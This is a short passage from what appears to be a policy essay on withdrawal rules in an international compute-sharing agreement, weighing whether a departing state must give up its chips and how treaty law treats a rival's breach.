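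Making a withdrawing state give up all its chips is harder to justify. A government that left because it no longer trusted its rival would be the least willing to give up its chips first, and many governments might refuse to join on those terms. A more acceptable rule might require a withdrawing state to return or disable only the chips it had received under the agreement, and to keep the rest under inspection until its notice period ended. Treaty law lets a state suspend its obligations when another party commits a serious breach, so a state that left because its rival had cheated would have a good claim to keep its chips if a third party had confirmed the cheating.
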